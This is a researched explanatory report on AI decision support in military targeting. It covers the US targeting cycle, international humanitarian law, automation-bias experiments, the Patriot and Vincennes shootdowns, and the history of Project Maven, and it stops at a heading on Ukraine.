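# AI decision support in military targeting: its effect on human judgement, and what states and civil society have asked of the United Nations

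## How a strike is decided and what AI adds

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to give people information, predictions or recommendations for a decision. Armed forces use these systems for supply, maintenance, war games and targeting, which means choosing what to attack and with what. In targeting, the software might pick out vehicles in drone video, rank suspected fighters by a score or suggest which unit should fire. A person then decides whether to strike. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) cites Ukrainian, Israeli and American systems already in use, as well as Chinese experiments. The main worry, which states have discussed at the United Nations since 2024, is that the person who formally decides may rely on the output and stop judging the case.

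Militaries have used computers to support these decisions for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a program follows fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same answer, and a user can check the calculation by hand. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and often nobody can check their output in this way. The paper also questions the word "support", because it assumes that the software helps human decision-makers, when in some reported cases it seems to have hindered them.

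### A planned strike

Armed forces describe targeting as a cycle that runs from a commander's aim to the strike and back. The number of steps differs from one doctrine to the next. The United States publishes its version in unusual detail, which makes it a convenient model. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the cycle has six phases, which can overlap or run out of order. (Doctrine lays down how a strike should come about. Practice may differ.)

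In the first phase, the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services in an operation, sets the aims and priorities, the standards for identifying a target, and who else may approve targets. AI contributes little here so far. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) regard its use at this level as more aspirational than actual, though war games run with AI may indirectly shape a commander's aims.

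People do most of the sifting in the second phase, target development. Analysts study the adversary as a set of systems, such as an air-defence network of radars, missile sites, airfields and command links, and look for the parts whose loss would matter. They open an electronic folder on each possible target to hold the intelligence, planning data and legal information. The first check, vetting, is optional. The commander asks the intelligence agencies whether the target is what the analysts take it to be, usually because a mistake seems likely or because civilians also use the place. The agencies' answer clarifies the risk but does not bind the commander. In the second check, validation, a board or similar body assesses whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when and how troops may use force). Validated targets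 go on a target list, some with restrictions. Hospitals, schools, religious sites and embassies belong on a separate no-strike list. The commanders of the air, land and sea forces then propose targets for the coming period, and staff merge these into one ranked draft.

An AI-DSS can feed this phase at almost every point:

- Object detection: a model trained on labelled pictures marks a vehicle or a launcher in an image, usually with a confidence figure.
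- Fused tracks: the software joins radar returns, sightings and intercepted signals that seem to belong to the same object, and shows the user one moving symbol.
- A score for a person: the software compares someone's movements, contacts or phone use with those of people whom analysts already suspect.
- Target nomination: the system proposes a person, object or place as a target before anyone has approved it, often because a score has passed some threshold.

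A score of this kind measures resemblance, which is weak evidence when the thing sought is rare. In an invented example, 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 belong to an armed group. The software correctly flags 95% of the members and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 950 members and 4,950 other people, so only about one flagged person in six is a member, even though the software is "95% accurate" for members and non-members alike. An analyst who does not know this may read a flag as a near-certainty instead of a reason to start looking. Someone also has to choose the score at which a person is flagged, possibly long before any strike. Blanchard and Bruun point out that these systems can move targeting decisions, such as what a generalised target looks like, back into design and development.

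In the third phase, specialists match weapons to targets, which is called weaponeering. Trained and certified staff also estimate collateral damage, the harm a weapon would probably do to nearby civilians and their property. Software can recommend a weapon and estimate civilian harm. According to Blanchard and Bruun, one American start-up advertised a chatbot that would help choose a munition and whose training data supposedly included military doctrine and the law of war. Where a strike might kill or injure civilians, the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out a decision made "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds set criteria, the decision goes to the secretary of defense or the president.

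The formal decision comes in the fourth phase. Operations and intelligence staff brief the commander, who approves, rejects or changes the draft list, and orders then go out to the units. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement but does not decide. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, likewise treats targeting as a command function, in which planners, operators, intelligence staff and lawyers contribute expertise and the commander answers for the result. In this phase, an AI-DSS can compare possible courses of action or summarise the folder in writing. The summary deserves more suspicion than it tends to get, because a commander who reads half a page instead of the folder cannot tell what the software left out.

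In the fifth phase, units plan and carry out the mission, and they are supposed to check again that the target's location and identity match the folder. In the sixth phase, assessment, analysts judge the damage, including damage to civilians, and may recommend another attack. An AI-DSS can compare images from before and after the strike or draft the report. Planners use the assessment in the next round, so an error that analysts miss can end up in the data they use.

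All this takes time. For air strikes, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the lead time for planning at 72 hours.

### A fast-moving target

Some targets are found too late to include in the plan, or move before the planned strike. For these, U.S. forces use dynamic targeting, normally within the current 24 hours of operations. The U.S. Air Force warns against equating dynamic targeting with mobile targets, because planners can often schedule a strike on something that moves, and a building can emerge as an urgent target. Dynamic targeting has its own six steps. In the table, the human tasks follow the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the right-hand column draws on the kinds of output described by Blanchard and Bruun, and by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco.

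| Step | What people do | What an AI-DSS can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensor operators and analysts notice a possible target | Object detection, an alert about unusual activity |
| Fix | Analysts confirm its identity and exact position | A match between several sensors or databases |
| Track | Crews keep it under watch and estimate how long the chance to strike will last | A fused track, an alert when the target reaches a given place |
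| Target | Operations staff validate it against the law and the orders, estimate civilian harm and propose options; the commander or a delegate approves one | A harm estimate, a recommended weapon or firing unit |
| Engage | A controller passes the order, the crew fires, and both watch for changes | A ready-formatted order, an updated picture of the area |
| Assess | Analysts make a first estimate of the damage | A comparison of images, a draft report |

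Dynamic targeting must meet the same legal standard as a planned strike, but staff may know less about the target before the attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept this as long as staff have enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can take a target through all six steps. For the most urgent class, time-sensitive targets such as a wanted enemy leader who has just been located, the joint force commander may accept a higher risk in advance and delegate the authority to strike further down the chain of command. Machine advice can therefore help most in dynamic targeting, where the people who receive it also have the least time to check its basis.

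### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some definitions include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish it from an AI-DSS in two ways. First, an autonomous weapon works only in the execution phase, whereas an AI-DSS can be used anywhere in the targeting cycle. Second, the weapon carries out a decision people made in advance, in general terms ("attack radars of this type in this area"), while an AI-DSS informs a person who makes the particular decision.

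If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian car for a military vehicle, it attacks the car unless something stops it, whereas an AI decision support system (AI-DSS) that makes the same mistake causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Safety measures for autonomous weapons focus on limits set in advance (target types, area, duration) and on ways to halt the weapon. The safety of an AI-DSS depends almost entirely on whether the user can challenge, correct or ignore a wrong output, and whether the user does so.

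The boundary is less firm than those definitions suggest. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which a human operator decides whether to fire at an object the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun use this example to argue that a system's category depends more on settings, orders and command arrangements than on the machine. Suppose the operator in manual mode has only a few seconds, sees only the computer's classification and confirms whatever comes up. A human has formally made the decision, but the missiles go where they would have gone in auto-fire mode. Blanchard and Bruun call the result a de facto autonomous weapon.

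Outsiders cannot easily tell whether approval has become a formality. An operator who almost never refuses a recommendation may have stopped thinking about them, or the system may be very accurate. To find out, someone would have to establish afterwards which recommendations were wrong and check whether those were the ones the operator refused.

Researchers mostly discuss two reasons why human approval can become a formality. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching and judging for oneself. It includes cases where a user looks no further because the software has raised no alarm. Opacity means that a user cannot find out how a system produced its output, or from what data. It can come from the model itself, because its millions of learned numbers do not translate into reasons. It can also come from secrecy, or from a chain of earlier systems whose workings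 the last user never sees.

Both can influence a decision long before the final approval. A system that ranks targets shapes what analysts look at, and a human may never see the targets it ranks low. Dorsey and Bo (2025) base their case in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* on this early influence. Drawing on press and other reports on the Israeli forces since October 2023, they argue that AI-DSS are now used to identify, select and nominate targets, which are legally significant acts, and that it is wrong to treat the systems as harmless aids. Their argument applies even if a human still takes the last step. How well it fits the facts depends on how those forces used their systems, which is disputed.

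### What the law asks of the people who decide

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs the conduct of armed conflict. For targeting, the central text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which states adopted in 1977. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but distinction, proportionality and precautions also exist as customary law, which binds every state. In plain words, the main duties are these:

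- Article 48 (distinction): the parties must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and direct their operations only against military objectives.
- Article 51 (protection of civilians, including proportionality): nobody may make civilians the object of attack, though civilians lose this protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. The article bans indiscriminate attacks. Among these it counts any attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
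- Article 57 (precautions): commanders and troops must take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose means and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum. They must call off or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, and warn civilians in advance where circumstances permit.
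- Article 36 (weapons review): a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

These duties apply at different points in the cycle. Staff verify targets mainly during target development and in the last check before firing. They assess proportionality once they have a weapon, a time and an estimate of harm to weigh against the expected advantage. The duty to call off an attack lasts until the weapon can no longer be recalled. The Protocol gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military gain. An AI-DSS can estimate the number of civilian casualties, but someone must still judge whether that number is "excessive" relative to the expected advantage.

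Articles 51 and 57 both depend on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a strike is not unlawful merely because it killed civilians. The quality of the advance information therefore matters greatly, whatever its source. IHL does not forbid commanders to rely on machines for some of that information, but how far they may do so is unsettled, and later sections cover the arguments. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, states categorically in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions on the use of force.

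An autonomous weapon plainly needs a review under Article 36, but software that recommends targets is not obviously a weapon, so a state could install it without a review. Blanchard and Bruun report the ICRC's view that a review is needed if an AI-DSS forms part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons. They also find that states have not yet dealt with the question systematically.

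### The case for the systems

Modern forces collect far more video, signals and reports than their analysts can review. Unread intelligence can contain the detail that would have stopped a bad strike, so a tool that searches all of it has a humanitarian use as well as a military one. Software also does not get tired. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who write for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, add that commanders with large staffs and rigorous procedures have made terrible mistakes without any AI. They cite the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015.

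The Belgrade case supports arguments both for and against AI decision support. According to the American government, planners meant to hit a Yugoslav procurement office but marked it in the wrong place on the map, and the databases they checked still listed the embassy at its old address. An AI system might have caught the error if it had compared those databases with more recent sources, but with only the same databases it would have repeated the error, probably with a high confidence figure attached.

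Perhaps the most attractive claim for AI is that it could give earlier warning of civilians. Blanchard and Bruun note that some commentators expect software that maps critical infrastructure to improve estimates of collateral damage. A detector might also watch a video feed continuously and alert the crew if people have walked into the area since staff made the estimate, which is when the duty to suspend an attack matters most. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* says that proponents expect fewer human errors and less civilian harm overall, but that reports from Gaza cast doubt on that expectation. The technology may well be capable of these things, but forces would have to buy it and set it up for that purpose.

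The best-known figure concerns staff numbers. In 2022, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, an AI-DSS, to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. The gain is large even if the comparison is rough, since nineteen years of other improvements separate the two dates. The figure measures labour, not how many of the targets were correct or how long a person spent on each.

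The dispute over speed is about how a headquarters uses the time it saves. It could examine each target more closely, which would help it meet the duty to verify. Or it could keep the time per target short and strike more targets, which exposes civilians to more attacks in a given period and leaves less chance for late information to arrive. The software permits either, and the commander's guidance in the first phase largely determines which happens.

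### What the UN bodies can and cannot do

Three UN-related forums come up again and again in this debate, and none of them can order a state to switch a system off. (The Security Council can bind states, but its five permanent members each have a veto.)

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions on weapons are recommendations, but they show how much support an idea has. The Assembly can also ask the Secretary-General for a report, set up talks or open treaty negotiations. If a UN conference fails to reach consensus on a treaty, the Assembly can adopt the text by a vote, as it did in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty. A treaty adopted this way binds only the states that join it.

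The First Committee is the UN General Assembly's committee for disarmament and international security. Every member state sits on it. It meets each autumn, debates and votes on draft resolutions, then sends them to the full Assembly for a final decision. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the Assembly first took up military AI in 2024, on the Committee's recommendation. Smaller groups of states had discussed it outside the UN before then.

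The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with its own meetings in Geneva. Its parties can add binding protocols, as they did in 1995 with a ban on blinding laser weapons, but they work by consensus, so a single state can hold up an agreement. A group of governmental experts under the CCW discusses lethal autonomous weapons, but its mandate does not cover software that advises a human.

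## Over-trust in automation before machine learning, 1988–2016

Psychologists working with NASA coined the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, after computers had taken over much of the routine work of flying airliners. Automation made flying safer overall, but it also seemed to produce mistakes that pilots had not made before. Skitka distinguishes two kinds in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem that the machine did not flag, and an error of commission by following the machine's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. In targeting, an analyst might miss people entering a building because the software raised no alert (omission), or accept the label "barracks" although a recent photograph in the folder shows a playground (commission).

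### The founding experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Eighty students sat alone at a screen and used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended which button to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong advice, and that the map and gauges were always right. Each student worked through 100 events. The aid gave correct advice on 88 of them, missed six and gave wrong advice on six.

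| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one student in the aided group resisted the wrong advice all six times, and 23% followed it every time. On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so they did not think it infallible. Those who felt that the aid had taken over the job of watching the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds.

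The aided students in the 1999 paper did better over all 100 events, although its abstract stresses the better performance of the unaided students, which held only for events that the aid missed. The aided students gave about eleven more correct responses than the unaided students where the aid was right and about six fewer where it was silent or wrong. At those rates per event, the benefit would disappear if the aid failed on roughly one event in five, though people would presumably trust such an aid less. This trade-off is harder to accept in targeting than in a simulator, because the law applies to each attack separately and a better average does not excuse a strike that nobody checked.

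Skitka then tested several remedies on another 144 students, a third of them working alone and the rest in pairs. Adding a second person made no difference. The word "Verify", which half of the participants saw next to every recommendation, and an instruction that they must check the aid's advice also had no effect. Only training that explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them helped. It cut errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on errors of omission. The second member of each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, so the experiment tested the effect of a busy colleague, which is probably what a headquarters would have, rather than a dedicated checker.

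People who follow automated advice that the gauges contradict may see the contrary evidence and discount it, or they may never look. To test these explanations, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine that an aircraft's computer indicated a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fire in the other, and told them how reliable each source was. Over 18 versions of the question, the students showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly chose the more reliable source. She concluded that errors of commission come mainly from a failure to check. If so, a display that puts the conflicting evidence beside the recommendation should help more than an order to verify. However, the evidence comes from a questionnaire, and few people in a real command post know exactly how reliable everything on the screen is.

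### Time, accountability and trust

Researchers in the engineer M. L. Cummings's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied the question in military planning. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, analysed the work of 16 people, mostly students, who had five minutes to match Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions. They could do this by hand or ask the computer for a plan that met the fixed constraints but was usually not the best available. In one of two rounds, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left. The odds that people used the automation doubled under this pressure (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.16 to 3.42).

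The plans did not get significantly worse, so greater reliance was not obviously a mistake. The best result under pressure came from a participant who accepted the computer's plan as good enough and then improved it by hand. Other participants refused to use an unfamiliar algorithm, and the researchers had the impression that these people had the most trouble with the new orders. Their refusal is an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject machine advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

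In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Cummings treats the choice of how much to automate as an ethical question as well as a technical one. Full automation often works best for rigid tasks with a low probability of failure, but few decisions in a command post fit that description.

Automation bias can occur without time pressure. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note that stress, workload and lack of time can worsen or reduce the bias. They also cite the British Post Office, where faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 branch managers. The people who believed the software had plenty of time to think, but they still considered mass theft more plausible than a computer error.

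In a cockpit study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Holding some of them accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been held so, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had not been there, which is a problem for any inquiry that relies on what operators recall.

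Long reliable service makes over-trust worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make significantly more errors of over-trust with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Checking less is sensible up to a point, since each check that confirms the machine's output seems like wasted effort. But a user who has stopped checking cannot notice when conditions change and the machine becomes less accurate. Users also get less practice at doing the task themselves. In 2009, the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 shut off and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. Critics then asked whether automation had left pilots with too little experience of flying without it.

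### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, they had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's computer classifies radar tracks using human-written rules and shows the results to the crew as icons on a screen. One input to those rules is identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

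In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. An IFF query brought no reply, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, in line with their rules of engagement, and killed both men in the aircraft. The RAF's board of inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities* gives three minutes, but for the longer interval from the classification to the destruction of the aircraft.

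The inquiry named eight contributory factors, and trust in the machine is only part of one of them:

- The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought that they should have fitted the known Iraqi threat much more tightly.
- The rules of engagement were too weak to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.
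- Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on generic threats and not on recognising false alarms.
- The battery was operating on its own. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
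- The battery did not have the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit, so the encrypted Mode 4 failed as well.
- Planners had set the route home without allowing for where the Patriots were.
- The instructions for flying without IFF were misleading.

Later in the campaign a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Breaking Defense, the Army had by then introduced new safety measures to put humans firmly in control. Less is publicly known about this second shootdown because the Defense Department published only a summary of the Defense Science Board's findings. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes a third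 incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response. Kahn and colleagues report that in at least some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification.

Patriot crews fired on nine ballistic missiles and two allied aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were attacks on their own side. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory records that this rate prompted the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre to ask for a separate study of human performance. Yet errors were very rare relative to the number of times a Patriot could have observed a friendly aircraft. The coalition flew some 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board put the number of such possible observations in the millions. Even with only one million, two shootdowns would mean an error rate of two in a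 million. Those two errors made up nearly a fifth of all engagements because there were only nine real missiles to engage. When real targets are rare, a single alarm is weak evidence, and the same is true of software that flags suspected fighters in a mostly civilian population.

Operators had some reason to trust Patriot. It responded to all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, none of them did any damage, and the Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success. The board also found that the system's largely automatic operation would have suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained for twelve years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the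 skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot system, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017, quoted in Breaking Defense) that an automated system becomes in effect fully automatic if its crew lacks adequate training. But "automation bias" only loosely describes the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. They checked the symbol through IFF, and that check failed too. They had almost nothing else to compare the symbol with, whereas the students in the laboratory had accurate gauges on the same screen as the aid. Most of the over-trust lay with the people who wrote the doctrine, the training and the classification rules.

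*Machine Failing* (2024) looks for an earlier cause, in the distance between soldiers and the contractors who write their software. It describes another Patriot fault, in which the system tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew this and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without a restart. By contrast, Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* suggests that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the loss of the Tornado. That is hard to reconcile with the British inquiry, which found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

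### The Vincennes, 1988

Fifteen years earlier, in 1988, an American crew had killed far more people without over-trusting its computer. During the Iran–Iraq war, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was one of the first to carry Aegis, a system that detects and tracks aircraft and missiles and guides the ship's own missiles to them. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending, which would have been consistent with an attack. The crew was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

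Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) treat this as algorithm aversion and say that the crew rejected a correct output. The 2024 study says, more cautiously, that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. That seems right, because people must take in advice before they can reject it, and neither account shows that the crew did so. They were in the middle of a fight and expected an attack, so they may have seen one. How well the system served them is also open to dispute, since *Machine Failing* counts the Vincennes among its cases of flawed software development. Either way, the system held correct data, but the people in charge did not absorb it in time to save the airliner.

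### Similar machines, different doctrines

Aegis and Patriot can do much the same things. In both, the crew can identify a radar track by hand or let the computer do it, and the system can either wait for a person to fire or fire by itself. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show how much depends on the organisation that runs the system.

The Army relied more on automation than the Navy did. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, on the grounds that a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. Critics found that Patriot training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. In the Navy, several qualified sailors work on identifying each track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that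 the IFF equipment may be faulty and tells crews to get as many air units as possible onto an unidentified contact.

Under the same passage of the manual, the crew must assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives. The Patriot crew did more or less this with the Tornado. A service can teach its crews to distrust an instrument and still tell them to treat a missing reply as proof of a threat, so the rule for what to do when a contact's identity is unknown may matter more than how sceptical the crew is of the machine.

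The comparison cannot show which doctrine is safer. It rests on one Aegis disaster and the Patriot incidents of a single campaign, and it does not count how often each system faced a comparable decision. The Navy manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. Kahn and colleagues conclude only that neither approach rules out a disaster.

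### Training, interfaces and doctrine after Patriot

The Defense Science Board asked for more operator involvement and control over Patriot, which would mean new software, displays and training. It also wanted a working Mode 4, better links between air-defence systems and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It noted that Mode 4 had already performed badly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The senior British officer who reviewed the Tornado inquiry added two simple recommendations, that every aircraft should test its IFF with a control authority after take-off and that the cockpit warning should come on for every kind of IFF failure. These two measures do not depend on anyone's state of mind, which is a strength because Skitka had found that reminders and a second person helped little.

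Giving operators more control is a less certain remedy. The F/A-18 pilot died after the Army had already tried to give people more control over the system, and the Vincennes crew had full control of theirs. Control helps if the operator has time, practice and another source of information. The experiments of the 1990s support training people about their own errors, although this training did not reduce errors of omission. Another limitation is that the subjects were students and airline pilots. Researchers have only recently run similar tests on future officers, as Kahn and colleagues did with West Point cadets in 2025.

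Some of this experience does not transfer to systems that learn from data. Patriot's classification rules were bad, but people had written them, so the board of inquiry could work out what they covered and recommend narrowing them. A large learned model has no such rules to correct. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) adds that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. An instructor could have taught Patriot crews that a descending aircraft whose IFF is not working can look like an anti-radiation missile. The list of known false alarms for a learned system is never complete, and the next update may change it.

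The laboratory result on checking is also harder to apply to software that scores suspected fighters. Skitka's students could have avoided nearly all their errors by looking at gauges that were always right. An analyst who receives a score has more time than a Patriot crew, perhaps days for a planned strike, but has no equally reliable way to check whether a man belongs to an armed group. The analyst may only be able to look up the same phone records and contacts that the software used to calculate the score.

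## Project Maven and opaque outputs, 2017–2023

Project Maven, the US Defense Department's best-known AI programme, began with software that marked objects in drone video. An analyst could look at the video and check whether a marked object was a truck. Within about five years, soldiers were using a much larger system to find targets, choose among them and send them for approval. As the system combined more kinds of data, it became harder for users to find out why a particular target had appeared on the map.

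### From drone video to target nomination

The idea came from Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. This account is from Kraus's (2026) *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Much of what the public knows about the programme comes from Manson's hundreds of interviews, and Kraus suggests readers may wonder whether she sometimes got a curated view.

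The demonstration impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who founded the project in April 2017. His memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), told the team to organise the labelling of data and to supply software that would detect objects in drone video, classify them and raise alerts. Analysts in the war against Islamic State could not keep up with the footage. By 2019, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues, American drones had recorded more than four million hours of video in the Middle East. The Department of Defense's news report *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* (2017) describes Cukor's plan to start with 38 classes of object and his hope that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. It also quotes him as saying that AI would not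 select targets in combat "any time soon".

Accounts of the early results conflict. In December 2017 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described the tools as already successful against Islamic State and popular with the intelligence staff who used them. According to Manson's book, special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some use from it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, adds that early models labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan the next year, mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. The accounts may concern different units. Still, few users probably counted errors carefully in the first weeks, while Manson had years of hindsight.

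The software sometimes detected what people had missed. During one live raid, it picked out someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. In another case, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when a shepherd walked into view, and an analyst took 40 seconds to spot him. When the team ran the same video through Maven, the software detected him in less than a second. Such a warning could save a civilian's life. But a test on one recording, chosen after the event, does not show how often the software raises false alarms, and a crew that gets many of them will probably start to ignore them.

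Google employees protested in 2018 when they discovered that their company was involved in Project Maven, and Google decided not to renew its contract. American forces in Afghanistan kept using Google's algorithms. After the contract ended in 2019, another company maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work.

*Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) explains that Cukor wanted a single digital map with white dots that a user could click to get coordinates for a strike. Several organisations worked on prototypes from 2018. The data-analysis company Palantir largely won, and its version became the Maven Smart System.

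It is debatable whether this was a change of purpose. Work's memo concerned only intelligence. *Point, click, destroy* interprets Manson's book as showing that Maven's founders meant from the start to speed up the whole process of finding and attacking targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) offers some support for this, as it identifies Cukor as the author of earlier draft papers on connecting intelligence with operations. The public description of the project probably changed more than the ambitions of Cukor, who ran it.

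The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps turned the system into a targeting tool through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to the Department of War, the series started in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps' headquarters. One of the corps' generals told a conference, as MeriTalk (2024) reported, that the early exercises used software to identify potential targets across a wide area and pass them digitally to a shooter. Probasco interviewed people who had worked on the system and describes how it supports a strike:

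- A soldier chooses an algorithm and runs it on satellite images or other sensor data.
- The system highlights images for an intelligence analyst to review.
- If the analyst and the targeting staff propose a target, the system carries the request up the chain of command.
- After approval, it passes the target to a firing unit and later stores the damage assessment.

Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Users ought to supervise such a system this way, but that requires people who know what good performance looks like and have time to notice a decline. Army leaders hoped that firing units would eventually make a thousand high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a targeting cell of 20 made all of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

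By 2026 American forces were using the Maven Smart System in the war on Iran, and the system received more than 179 data feeds, according to GZERO Media (2026).

### Ukraine from 2022

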